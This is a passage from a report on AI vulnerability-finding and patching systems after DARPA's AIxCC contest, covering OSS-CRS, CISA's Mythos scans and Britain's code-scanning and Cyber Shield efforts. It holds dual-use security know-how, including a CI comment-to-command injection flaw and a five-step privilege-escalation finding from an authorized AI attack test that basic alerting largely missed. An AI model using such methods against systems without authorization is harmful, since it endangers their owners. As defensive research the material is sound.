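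Other flaws can be reached only if the input meets a logical condition. For example, if a program decompresses its input before using it, a fuzzer that changes a few bytes of the compressed file usually corrupts the file. A model can instead write the dangerous data and then compress it. The systems got past text patterns, URL encoding and mathematical checks in the same way.

Models were especially useful for analyzing code changes, and 15 of the 22 flaws came from delta scans. A model can start from the changed code and reason backward to an input that reaches it. Atlantis and 42-b3yond-6ug's system also had directed fuzzing, an older technique that steers a fuzzer toward a chosen part of the program. Directed fuzzing found no delta-scan flaws that the systems without it had missed.

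The evidence that models were responsible for the systems' results is indirect, since nobody ran the same system with its models switched off. But Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain consisted mostly of basic fuzzing plus models, and each found several flaws that fuzzing alone did not find.

The instructions a team gave its models also mattered. Kim and colleagues had Atlantis attack 11 types of Java flaw, with ten attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 33% of attempts with an early version of the instructions and in 86% with the final version, which explained how to trigger each type. With the final instructions, four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored between 81% and 86%. The team ran this test on its own benchmark while improving the system, so the absolute numbers are probably too high. Still, better instructions made a much larger difference than the choice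 among these four models.

Neither the contest systems nor the laboratory fuzzing found seven of the 63 flaws. Two were in curl, where the input had to go through several steps of encryption or bit manipulation, and the models' small errors added up. Others were behind a single harness in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, with six flaws that made the program hang or use up its memory. Once the fuzzer found an easy way to make the program hang, it kept triggering the same hang and never got past it. A person would fix the first hang and continue testing, but none of the systems tried that.

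Hangs were also hard to repair. Of the seven Java flaws that neither the contest systems nor the laboratory agents could patch, four were infinite loops. A crash leaves a stack trace that helps locate the mistake, but a hang usually leaves very little information. Atlantis tried to make up for this by recording, 30 times in a row, what a hanging Java program was doing, but it still did not fix these loops.

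### Wireshark and the full disks

Stability problems accounted for most of the score gap. Zhang and colleagues' main example is Wireshark, which the systems received in the third of the final's seven phases. Wireshark has 47 harnesses, each about 20.9 gigabytes once compiled, so a full set needs about one terabyte. A system that did not manage its disk space carefully would run out.

Buttercup gained few points after the third phase, and RoboDuck gained few after the fourth. A full disk is the most likely cause for both, but the teams did not send the organizers enough data to prove it. RoboDuck was also still working on first-phase projects during the third phase, so it may not have been clearing away finished work. Atlantis kept running, but building Wireshark took most of the 30 minutes Atlantis allowed for each repair. Atlantis failed to patch at least one Wireshark flaw that one of its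 agents later fixed in the laboratory.

The unscored practice rounds had already exposed similar problems. A filename that was too long stopped Buttercup in the second round, after three of 18 challenges. In *All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain*, a talk by the FuzzingBrain team, Huang, Sheng and colleagues report that several of the system's processes saved PoVs under the same filename, so failed attempts overwrote good ones. Team Atlanta found its worst bug hours before the final deadline. Atlantis refused to patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, to avoid altering the harnesses, but in a last test the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in every project's name.

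Atlantis gained most of its lead from the third phase onward, when several of its rivals were struggling or had stopped. Its win is therefore weak evidence that eight repair agents are better than Buttercup's single workflow, though its separate subsystems may well have helped it keep running. Outside a contest, an engineer on duty could clear a full disk and restart the system.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

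Zhang and colleagues found many semantically incorrect patches, even from the best systems.

| | Share of patches that were incorrect |
|---|---|
| Atlantis | 16% |
| Buttercup | 21% |
| Claude Code (laboratory) | 38% |
| MultiRetrieval (laboratory) | 46% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the laboratory agents because they attempted every planted flaw, while Atlantis and Buttercup attempted only those they could trigger. All 11 of Shellphish's counted patches were correct, perhaps partly because the flaws it patched were easier to fix. RoboDuck got 68% of its patches wrong and FuzzingBrain got 77% wrong, mainly because of bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges.

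Many of the laboratory agents' bad patches stopped the symptom without fixing its cause. When a program was stuck in an infinite loop, an agent might add a fixed limit on repetitions and leave the faulty logic alone. Other patches changed the program's behavior in ways the tests did not cover. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colors along the edges of pictures. Another was meant to stop an archive from placing files outside its folder, but it also rewrote links it should only have checked. In shadowsocks, one patch made part of a function unreachable.

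The more accurate systems tested each patch against several PoVs, fuzzed the patched program briefly, or had a model review the patch. These checks helped but did not catch every bad patch. By Kim and colleagues' count, Atlantis's patches for 42 flaws passed every test, but the organizers accepted only 31 after reading them. After the contest, Kim and colleagues found that Atlantis's patch for a real flaw in PDFBox was identical to the one the maintainers adopted.

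Zhang and colleagues needed a full person-week to check each laboratory agent's patches by hand. An expert's week costs much more than the model bills, which were $120 and $222, and a state project would have to pay for it whichever model it used.

### Dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI

About 94% of the finalists' spending on models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI, with roughly 70% going to Anthropic alone. Google and xAI shared the rest. Of the leading systems, Buttercup depended most on a single vendor, with $20,600 of its $21,100 going to Anthropic. Even its laptop version needs an account with at least one commercial model provider, according to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025).

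The teams also depended on the vendors' usage limits. Anthropic's standard limits were too low for Atlantis, and the contest organizers negotiated an increase of more than fourfold. During the practice rounds, Team Atlanta ran into quotas and unexplained outages. In response, it sent all requests through a software layer that could switch between vendors, and ran agents from different vendors side by side.

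This variety would have protected Atlantis fairly well against the loss of one vendor. Its Prism agent used only an OpenAI model and produced patches that passed the tests for 29 of the 39 flaws it attempted. Vincent, which used only a Google model, did so for 27 of 37. But no repair agent could have finished a patch without a commercial model.

A weaker model can also make a system much less effective. Huang and colleagues ran FuzzingBrain on 19 code changes with eight commercial models. It produced 18 PoVs and 19 patches with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 12 PoVs and seven patches with the older GPT-4o. A project that has to use a less capable model might therefore lose more of its ability to repair flaws than to find them.

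Two teams fine-tuned open-weight models by training them further on their own examples, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final. It ran a model based on Meta's Llama on its own cloud machines. This model chose which pieces of code to fetch, and a commercial model then wrote the patch. Fetching the right code can make a patch more likely to compile. In an earlier test on the web server nginx, the open-source agent Aider produced code that compiled in five of 20 attempts without two needed definitions, and in 18 of 20 with them. Kim and colleagues' breakdown of the final by agent omits the agent that used the Llama model, so that agent's contribution is unknown.

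The FuzzingBrain team put a lot of effort into trying Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models for parts of its system. In one test, the models had to locate 14 flaws in nginx, but not prove or fix them. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found 11, the best open-weight model found eight, and two others found seven each. The team decided that its results did not justify switching, and it had no time for fine-tuning. Fourteen flaws are too few to estimate the size of the gap reliably, but a team competing for millions of dollars had no reason to use a weaker model.

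Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the whole contest. Fine-tuning was expensive, its results were uncertain and suitable training data was hard to get, while prompting a commercial frontier model was more predictable. Spending also did not affect the score, so teams gained no points by running a cheaper model of their own. The researchers suggest that future contests include a separate track for open models.

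No finalist ran its whole system on open-weight models, so the contest results don't show how much a project would lose by giving up commercial ones. The finalists also used models from mid-2025, which are now out of date. By early 2026, newer coding agents had done strikingly well at repairing vulnerabilities.

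## Making the contest's tools usable after the contest

All seven finalists published their systems, as DARPA required, but very few people outside the original teams could run them. By May 2026, the owners had archived two of the seven code repositories and three more were inactive, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, 2026), a talk by the Georgia Tech student who leads the main effort to make the systems reusable.

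### Why the published systems were hard to reuse

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on that effort, examines the code of all seven systems. A CRS needs software to start its parts, pass files between them, test patches and track spending on models, and every team had built its own. Five teams used the same open-source program, LiteLLM, to route requests to models, but each wrote its own budget controls around it. Whenever a cloud company or model vendor changes its interface, each team has to update its own code.

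The systems also depended on a Microsoft Azure cloud environment that closed after the final. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage, and it used Azure directly to add machines while running. Trail of Bits, Theori and the FuzzingBrain team later released standalone versions of their systems, and Shellphish wrote a guide to running its system locally. Trail of Bits adjusted its laptop version of Buttercup to fit the AI budget of a single software project.

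Finally, the systems' components were hard to separate. Someone who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzers with Buttercup's patching would have had to rewrite one of them inside the other system. These are ordinary engineering problems, and a government team could solve them without a vendor's help.

### How OSS-CRS works

Members of Team Atlanta built OSS-CRS, a framework for running other people's CRSs on ordinary machines. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, took it over as a project in April 2026, as Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*.

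The user supplies the source code, packaged in OSS-Fuzz's format, and a configuration file that lists the CRSs to run and the processor cores, memory and model budget for each. The rest takes three commands. For the image parser described earlier, which reserves 64 bytes for the photographer's name, they would work like this:

1. *Prepare* builds the containers that hold each CRS's tools. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, separate from other programs on the machine. These containers don't depend on the parser, so the user can keep them for other targets.
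2. *Build-target* compiles the parser in whatever versions the CRSs need and saves a snapshot of the finished build.
3. *Run* starts the CRSs. A fuzzing CRS generates image files until an overlong name crashes the parser, then submits that file as a PoV. A patching CRS picks up the PoV, reads the code and writes a patch. A helper container restores the snapshot, applies the patch and recompiles only what changed. The patching CRS can then rerun the PoV and the parser's own tests.

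Each CRS has its own containers and network, with fixed limits on processor cores and memory. If one CRS runs out of memory, as Lacrosse's scheduling machine did in the contest final, the others keep working.

The CRSs communicate only through shared folders, where they exchange test inputs, PoVs, patches and reports of suspected flaws. OSS-CRS stores identical files only once, but it keeps two different images that trigger the same overflow. Separate triage components handle such duplicates. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) list one from RoboDuck among the additions that May.

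The CRSs send all their requests to language models through a proxy. It gives each CRS its own key and a budget in dollars, and rejects requests once the budget runs out. Without such a limit, a single CRS can spend more than $1,000 an hour, according to Chin and colleagues.

The team took a little over eight person-days to move Atlantis's three bug-finding subsystems to OSS-CRS. It left out some parts, including a hybrid fuzzing component that had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's contest results. By August 2026 the team had ported components from every finalist, but many of the available parts are still designed to use a commercial AI model. OpenSSF's *CRS Registry* lists seven ready-to-use patching systems, of which four are built around coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google, and three are repair agents from Atlantis.

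### Running it on an isolated network

OSS-CRS can use a locally hosted model. According to OpenSSF's *LLM Providers Through LiteLLM Proxy*, the developers have checked that it works with vLLM, a program that serves open-weight models from the user's own hardware, and have run the CRS and the model on one machine. In the sample configuration, the proxy sends a CRS's requests for Claude Opus 4.5 to Qwen, an open-weight model, so the CRS needs no changes.

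The Qwen model in the example has only 0.6 billion parameters, and the test succeeds if the model outputs a greeting. This shows that the connection works, but not that a local model can find or repair anything through it. Swapping models can also fail without a clear error. For example, some newer models reject a setting called temperature, which older CRSs send with every request.

Team Atlanta has since released *crs-opencode*, a patching CRS designed for open-weight models. Its configuration template covers models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and gpt-oss families, but the team published no performance results with it. The CRS submits the first patch that the agent finishes and does not rerun the tests to confirm that the patch passes, so a project that used it would have to rerun them itself.

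At least one national laboratory already runs the same serving software. Jefferson Lab uses vLLM and LiteLLM to serve open-weight models on four 80-gigabyte graphics processors. It offers them as a general service for its users and does not mention a CRS. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss would fit in the laboratory's 320 gigabytes of graphics memory. The default model for crs-opencode would need further compression, because its 480 billion parameters take up about 480 gigabytes even at one byte each.

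Installation on an isolated network would take more work. The *prepare* step normally downloads containers from the internet, and many programs download other software while they compile. Staff would have to collect all of this on a connected machine, inspect it and transfer it to the isolated network. OpenSSF explains how to make OSS-CRS accept an organization's internal security certificates, but it gives no procedure for a fully disconnected installation. Such an installation looks feasible, though there is no published example of one.

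Separating the containers stops CRSs from interfering with one another, but the proxy can still send prompts to an outside vendor. Chin and colleagues write that they sent no data to external services during their tests. That can't be quite right, because the same preprint describes using Claude and GPT-4o, which run on their vendors' servers. A project with secret code should also block outside connections at its own network boundary.

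OSS-CRS can also run without a model, since its simplest component is a wrapper around libFuzzer. A project that uses a local model can use CRSBench, a set of test problems from the contest and Team Atlanta's own collection, to measure how much performance it loses. Some of those problems may be in newer models' training data, so good scores would need to be confirmed on private code.

### What the tools have found since the contest

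Several counts of the results are in circulation.

| Published | System | Flaws | Projects | Response from maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
| March 2026 | Atlantis on OSS-CRS | 10 | 8 | 3 fixed, 1 confirmed |
| Spring 2026 | FuzzingBrain, new total | 103 | 56 | 70 confirmed |
| April and May 2026 | Team Atlanta with OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 9 fixed, 8 confirmed |
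| August 2026 | Atlantis on OSS-CRS | 7 | 6 | Not given |

The ten flaws in the March preprint were found on a single machine with 32 processor cores. Each of the eight projects got half of that machine for up to 24 hours and at most $50 for models, so the models cost at most $400 in total, a small fraction of what Atlantis spent on models in the contest final.

The figure of 25 flaws in 16 projects probably comes from a broader campaign. Diecks gives it as the total for Team Atlanta's work with OSS-CRS, which included PHP, a programming language, and U-Boot, a program that starts many small devices. Woeste later added the maintainers' responses.

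The drop from ten flaws to seven is harder to explain. In the August conference abstract, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) also report one high-severity flaw instead of three, and give no reason for either change. Six of the original ten reports had still received no reply in March, so maintainers may have later rejected some or judged them less serious. The team tested eight projects, and some may have had no flaws. The most dependable figure is the 17 flaws that maintainers had fixed or confirmed by May.

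FuzzingBrain's own page lists the 62 flaws in 26 projects, including two in Ghidra, a tool the NSA publishes for analyzing compiled programs. The team had a model write fuzzing harnesses, then typically fuzzed each target for 20 hours or more. The team says fewer than 5% of its reports are false, but maintainers had not yet confirmed 19 of the 62. Some of the confirmed flaws are probably in test code rather than in the software people use. Two of the six in the printing system CUPS are in functions whose names begin with "fuzz", which suggests that they are in harnesses.

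Most of the 41 flaws that FuzzingBrain added in the spring came from a two-week campaign on libraries connected with the Chromium browser. The system wrote 472 harnesses for 58 libraries. The team reported 30 flaws, 16 of which maintainers had confirmed at the time. It discarded another 52 crashes after checking, for instance, whether an attacker could cause the same crash through the library's public functions. Without this filtering, well over half of the reports would have been useless to maintainers.

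The 42-b3yond-6ug team has since found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components, and 10 elsewhere. Woeste does not break these numbers down by severity. None of the teams can say how many flaws its system missed, because nobody knows how many these projects contain.

Former competitors now compare their results in OpenSSF's Cyber Reasoning Systems Special Interest Group. Because some maintainers had reacted badly to unannounced AI-written patches, the group suggested first opening an issue with the evidence, an explanation of how the system found the flaw, and the patch attached for consideration. The same advice would apply to a state project that reports a flaw in a public software library.

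### Prizes, hospitals and military messaging

To earn a share of the $1.4 million in integration prizes from DARPA and ARPA-H, teams must show that critical infrastructure organizations use their tools, according to Axios. Diecks described the requirement more loosely on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), saying that DARPA was rewarding teams for proving their systems on real open-source projects. Finding flaws in a library that a hospital uses is much easier than getting the hospital to run a CRS.

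Neither agency appears to have published a list of who earned the prizes. Theori probably received one, since it kept working with DARPA after the contest in what it calls a bounty program for flaws in critical open-source software.

ARPA-H committed $20 million in total. Its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* makes clear that this sum included contest prizes, so only part of it was available for later work. Axios describes the $20 million as a contribution toward bringing the teams' technology into medical devices, health IT and biotechnology. ARPA-H wants the integration prizes to reach hospital systems, but it names no hospital that has adopted one of the tools.

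In September 2026 DARPA selected Xint, Theori's security-testing business, to examine messaging applications used across the Department of War. The work covers applications developed inside the department, open-source projects and proprietary products, according to the company's press release, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026). Xint will analyze both source code and compiled programs, using a service it launched the same month.

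For its application to DARPA, Xint scanned the Android version of the encrypted messenger Signal for an hour and found three errors that made the app crash. Signal fixed them in version 8.11. Crashes are a nuisance for soldiers who rely on the app, but a flaw that let an attacker read messages or learn a user's location would be more dangerous, and Xint doesn't claim to have found one. Xint also doesn't name the AI models behind its platform, so outsiders can't judge whether a model vendor could interrupt the work.

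The Xint award is the closest documented case of a federal body using a finalist's technology on government software, but there DARPA selected a company to do research with that company's own commercial platform. No agency was running one of the published systems itself. Carney told reporters in 2025 that the contest's organizers met regularly with more than 40 agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Transportation. None of the announcements from DARPA, ARPA-H or OpenSSF names an agency that runs a finalist's CRS on its own code, though an agency might be doing so and have good reasons not to disclose it.

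### What a state project would need

A state project could run these tools on software it has written, because it has the source code. The OSS-Fuzz service is for open-source software, and Trail of Bits advises owners of closed code to host their own copy of it. OSS-CRS doesn't require the service and accepts a private repository if the files follow the OSS-Fuzz format.

That format requires a description of the build environment, a build script, and at least one fuzzing harness. Functional tests are optional, but without them the system cannot check whether a patch has broken something else. The build has to give the same result on any machine, and on an isolated network it has to work without downloading anything. Old internal software often compiles only on one particular server, so meeting these requirements could take longer than installing OSS-CRS. The parts of Atlantis that Team Atlanta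 ported handle C, C++ and Java, but not other languages such as Python.

Writing the harnesses is outside the scope of OSS-CRS. A project could use a model to draft them, as FuzzingBrain and Google do, but would have to check the drafts. A harness that calls a library's functions in the wrong order produces crashes that could never happen in practice, and one that calls only a trivial function finds nothing. FuzzingBrain's team audited 586 harnesses already in use at OSS-Fuzz and submitted 53 corrections. The *run* command also takes one harness at a time, so a program with dozens of them, such as Wireshark, needs a schedule for running them.

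Theori's system, RoboDuck, used fuzzing as a backup, although Diecks said on the OpenSSF podcast that it relied purely on language models and so might suit projects with no fuzzing setup. Its PoVs also went through the contest's harnesses. RoboDuck's agents could probably read unprepared code and point out suspicious places, but someone would still need a way to run the code and confirm the findings.

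Chin and colleagues ran their test on a fairly ordinary server, so computing power would not be much of an obstacle to a small trial. A large local model would need considerably more expensive hardware.

Reviewers would be the hardest requirement to meet. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of coding agents and commercial models on the contest's 63 planted flaws. Each combination got the crashing input and three attempts per flaw. The best repaired about 45 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier laboratory test. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, about 20% from the best combination and about 40% from the weakest were still wrong.

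The team read all 630 results by hand and found 145 semantically incorrect patches. Most often, the patch stopped the crash but changed what the program did. For example, several agents correctly checked for a missing value but left the function early, skipping work the program still needed to do. For a flaw modeled on one in the logging library Log4j, many agents allowed remote lookups through approved protocols, when the correct repair was to disable the lookups entirely.

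Having another model choose among several candidate patches helped. Three candidates were usually enough, and more did not reliably improve the choice. The model still selected some wrong patches, so a person who knows the software has to read every patch the system proposes. In a classified project that person also needs a clearance, and the people best able to review the patches are probably busy writing the software.

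### Closed binaries, bad settings and stolen passwords

Most projects also run software they did not write, such as firewalls, device drivers and office programs, and often have only the compiled binaries. OSS-CRS compiles its targets from source, so it cannot test or patch these products. Xint's new service is meant to find flaws in binaries, but it is commercial, and in most cases the supplier would still have to provide the fix.

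The tools also cannot find bad settings when the code itself is correct. If an administrator leaves a database open to the whole network, the database may work exactly as designed, so a fuzzer has no crash to find. Finding this kind of mistake requires checking the running systems and their permissions.

The intruder in GAO's example got in with stolen passwords, which these tools would not have stopped either. To catch that kind of attack, a project needs someone to monitor the network for unusual activity on employees' accounts.

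## CISA's AI scanning of federal code, and Britain's Cyber Shield

The finalists' tools need source code that someone has already packaged with a harness, and they usually need a crash to confirm each flaw. CISA and several British agencies have instead rented commercial AI and used it directly on government systems.

CISA leads the defense of civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid and water utilities, protect themselves from hackers. It can also issue binding directives on how civilian agencies secure their systems. Those directives do not apply to military and intelligence systems, so a classified state project would probably fall outside CISA's authority. CISA's experience with rented AI is still relevant to such a project.

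### The 2024 pilot

CISA first tested AI tools for finding vulnerabilities in federal systems between late 2023 and early 2024, under an executive order from President Biden. The agency wanted to know whether products that use AI, including language models, detect vulnerabilities better than products that don't. It summarized the results in a fact sheet, *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*.

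CISA chose a task with a clear, testable definition of accuracy and considered only products available by the end of 2023. It tried them during security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment, and concluded that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools. Some products took analysts a long time to learn and might bring only a negligible improvement, and some behaved unpredictably and were hard to troubleshoot.

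The fact sheet doesn't name the products or give detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how close the comparison was. The products are also older than the models that systems in the AIxCC final mainly relied on. The pilot is therefore poor evidence of what AI can find now, but the concern it raised about analysts' time still applies, as British teams found in 2026.

### How CISA got access to Mythos

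In early April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It gave the model to more than 40 companies and organizations rather than releasing it publicly. Axios' *Scoop* revealed that month that CISA was not among them, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model's capabilities. The NSA was already using the model, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reportedly been testing it.

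The federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, gave a different account on April 28, saying that no federal agency had deployed Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic's Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026). He may have meant only civilian agencies, or he may not have counted testing as deployment. Barbaccia had told cabinet agencies that the White House budget office was preparing a controlled rollout. But he had seen only laboratory evaluations, and said "the jury is still out" on how the model would perform against a network with alarms and human defenders.

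By early June, officials were discussing whether CISA should coordinate Mythos scans of federal agencies' networks for security flaws, including those visible from the internet, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). CISA received full access around June 10, DiMolfetta reported a week later in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By then Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the June 12 export order, so the order apparently did not end CISA's access to the older preview model.

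On July 6, Raphael Satter reported for Reuters that CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was using Mythos to scan source code in government repositories. The team also runs security assessments and hacking exercises across government. Satter cited three anonymous sources, and CISA did not confirm the report.

Scanning repositories covers less than officials discussed in June, because it can miss outdated versions and bad settings on running systems. CISA may also be scanning live networks with Mythos, but Satter's sources described only code scanning.

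### What CISA has found

Two of Satter's sources said the scans had already uncovered a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had scanned, what kinds of flaws it had found or how severe they were. It is also unclear which agencies the scans covered and how many flaws those agencies have fixed. As of early December 2026, CISA does not appear to have published any results.

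"A large number" could therefore mean hundreds of confirmed, exploitable flaws or a long list of unchecked suspicions. The sources did not say which. British engineers who tried a similar code review found that many of the model's serious-looking reports were exaggerated or not exploitable, so an unconfirmed count from CISA would not mean much.

Satter also doesn't say whether the repositories were public. If they were private, CISA must have found an acceptable way to let a vendor's model read government code. Anyone running a state project would want to know how, and whether Anthropic kept any of the data.

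### Complaints about missing guidance

Outside CISA, some agency chief information officers, who run the government's computer systems, could not get Mythos, and others did not know how they were supposed to use it. In Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), five people described the frustration, which was mostly with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

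One of the five said there was a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic, while private companies were free to use the model. Another said the office had not briefed agencies on Mythos. Anthropic held its own briefings for federal CIOs in early May.

A fourth source did not blame the White House, saying the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases. The source added that access would be no "magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to validate each flaw and decide what to do about it. Several CIOs had stopped waiting and were working with industry to patch faster, hear about new flaws sooner and automate more of the repairs. That work would be useful whichever model finds the flaws, and an agency can do it without a frontier model of its own.

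CISA, too, received Mythos without clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta. But agencies' options improved over the summer. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June, directs CISA to help agencies get AI security tools. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, promised federal partners access to an AI platform within days.

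In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available through a federally authorized version of ChatGPT Enterprise, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). This gave agencies a second vendor, but the federal version may refuse advanced security work, as the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol usually does.

### Staff and budget cuts

CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive counted more than a thousand departures, including experts in AI security. The agency's chief AI officer left in 2025, and CISA had not replaced her by May 2026. Trump's budget proposal for the next fiscal year would cut up to $707 million and 766 more jobs.

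The administration has since partly changed course. In late June, the Secretary of Homeland Security promised to refill about 600 jobs at CISA. By September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Filling all 600 jobs would replace at most about 60% of the people who left. CISA is also still losing experienced staff. Lindsey Cerkovnik, its vulnerability response chief, planned to start a new job in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

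Nobody has shown that the cuts delayed CISA's access to Mythos, and Axios reported that the connection was unclear. The cuts probably do more harm after a scan, because a model can produce reports faster than people can check them, and CISA's staff then have to reach the right agency and make sure it repairs the flaw. Andersen warned reporters in June that AI was not "a magic wand" for fixing vulnerabilities. Some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts, so more staff alone may not be enough.

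### Britain's code-scanning hackathons

The British government has published much more about a similar effort than CISA has about its own. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre organized weekly hackathons in which staff from nine government organizations used frontier models to search public government code. The center is a partnership between the science ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. Its *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the method and the results.

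The British government's new source code is open by default, so the teams could send it to model vendors with little extra review. The organizers gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools, which ended up quite different from one another.

- One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, and each agent challenged the work of the one before. In one case an agent lowered the rating of a flaw after discovering that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked the results line by line before reporting anything.
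- Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave a model their ranked results as leads. The model read the source code, tried to combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack, and then checked whether the attack was plausible.
- A third department turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude, so that different people could repeat the same checks on any repository.

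The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on models over the month, or about £32 per finding. That figure excludes staff time, and the departments already knew about and had contained some of the weaknesses. The departments fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

One critical flaw was in the automation around a repository for an important digital service. GitHub, which hosts the code, can run tasks automatically when something happens in a repository. It normally restricts tasks triggered by an unknown contributor's code change, but in this repository a comment on a proposed change could also start a task, and the restrictions did not apply to comments. The task copied text from the comment into its deployment settings, and a later step executed that text. An outsider could therefore run a command on the machine handling the task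 by writing it in a comment, then possibly steal access tokens and tamper with the code.

The AIxCC systems would almost certainly have missed this flaw, because it causes no crash and a comment box has no harness. A model that reads the code and the automation files together can follow the text from one to the other. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre says traditional scanners cannot trace flaws between services in this way.

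### The AI Security Institute attacks its own cloud

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent two weeks looking for bad settings in its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* is especially relevant to a state project that trains AI, because such a project would also have many researchers sharing computers and some data that most of them may not access.

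The team tried three methods on a separate staging copy of the platform that held no real data. The platform runs on Amazon's cloud. The team assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and wanted to gain more permissions, read other researchers' data or steal credentials.

| Method | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source code review | A commercial coding agent read the platform's code and reported problems | The most reports of serious flaws, many of them exaggerated or not exploitable |
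| Automated attack | An AI agent tried to reach forbidden data in the staging copy | Found a serious flaw in how the platform separated users |
| Supervised attack | A security researcher directed a coding agent and approved each action | Found the same flaw |

Exploiting that flaw required chaining five steps, which let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without those people clicking on anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time. AISI then fixed the flaw, which was also in the real platform.

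A bad setting does not cause a crash that could confirm it, so AISI had the agent try to read data that an ordinary researcher should not see. If the agent succeeded, that proved a setting was wrong. A government project could run the same kind of test on a copy of its own systems, provided the copy has the same permissions as the original.

Source code review took almost no effort to set up, but it ended up requiring the most human time. Experienced engineers had to work out which reports mattered, because some described deliberate design choices and others described problems that another part of the code already prevented. If CISA's team is reviewing repositories in the same way, it probably faces a similar burden, with code that its own staff did not write.

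The exercise also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take over credentials and unexpected network traffic.

The low cost is a little misleading because it excludes two weeks of work by engineers, security staff and AI specialists. AISI did not say which models it used, and it cannot know how many bad settings the models missed. Still, the five-step attack is strong evidence that current models can find serious mistakes in a working government system.

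### Cyber Shield

Britain wants to turn this kind of work into a permanent national defense. On July 7, 2026, the NCSC announced Cyber Shield. *UK Announces AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) describes it as a custom system of AI agents. SecurityWeek notes that the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, had mentioned a blueprint for Cyber Shield in a lecture in May.

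Under the NCSC's plan, "red" agents would look for weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure while "blue" agents would defend them in real time. The networks' owners would control the agents. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the system needs six core functions. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC acknowledges that some functions will need significant research.

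The NCSC and the science ministry are responsible for developing Cyber Shield. The ministry has since merged with the business department, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the Cabinet Office has approached AI companies for help. The NCSC has also invited AI companies, universities and infrastructure operators to help develop the blueprint. The government does not appear to have named a model or a main contractor.

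The NCSC announced Cyber Shield as a plan with no completion date. Testing is due to start with network defenders in government and critical industries, before the NCSC looks for commercial products that could work on a larger scale.

The NCSC calls Cyber Shield a "sovereign" capability but expects to rely on frontier AI companies, and the models named in the British case studies are American. Britain could own the agents and control where they run, yet still lose access to the models behind them if the US issued another export order like the one in June. To avoid that, Britain would need a model it can run itself, or at least agents that can switch quickly between vendors.

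### What the governments own and what they rent

Neither government is known to have used its own model in any of this work. Their own resources are mostly staff expertise, access to the systems and, in Britain, the software around the models.

| Program | What the government owns | What it rents or buys |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's 2024 pilot | The test method and controlled environment | The AI products |
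| CISA's Mythos scans | The assessment team; any tools it has built are undisclosed | The model |
| British hackathons | The teams' pipelines and reusable instructions | The models and code hosting |
| AISI's cloud test | The attack test, built on AISI's open-source evaluation framework | The models, coding agents and cloud |
| Cyber Shield (planned) | The blueprint and some existing network scanning | Probably the models, through partnerships |

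If the British teams lost their models, the team that started with conventional scanners could still run them and get a ranked list of problems, but it would lose the step that combines weaknesses into an attack. The team with six agents would have to stop until it found another model.

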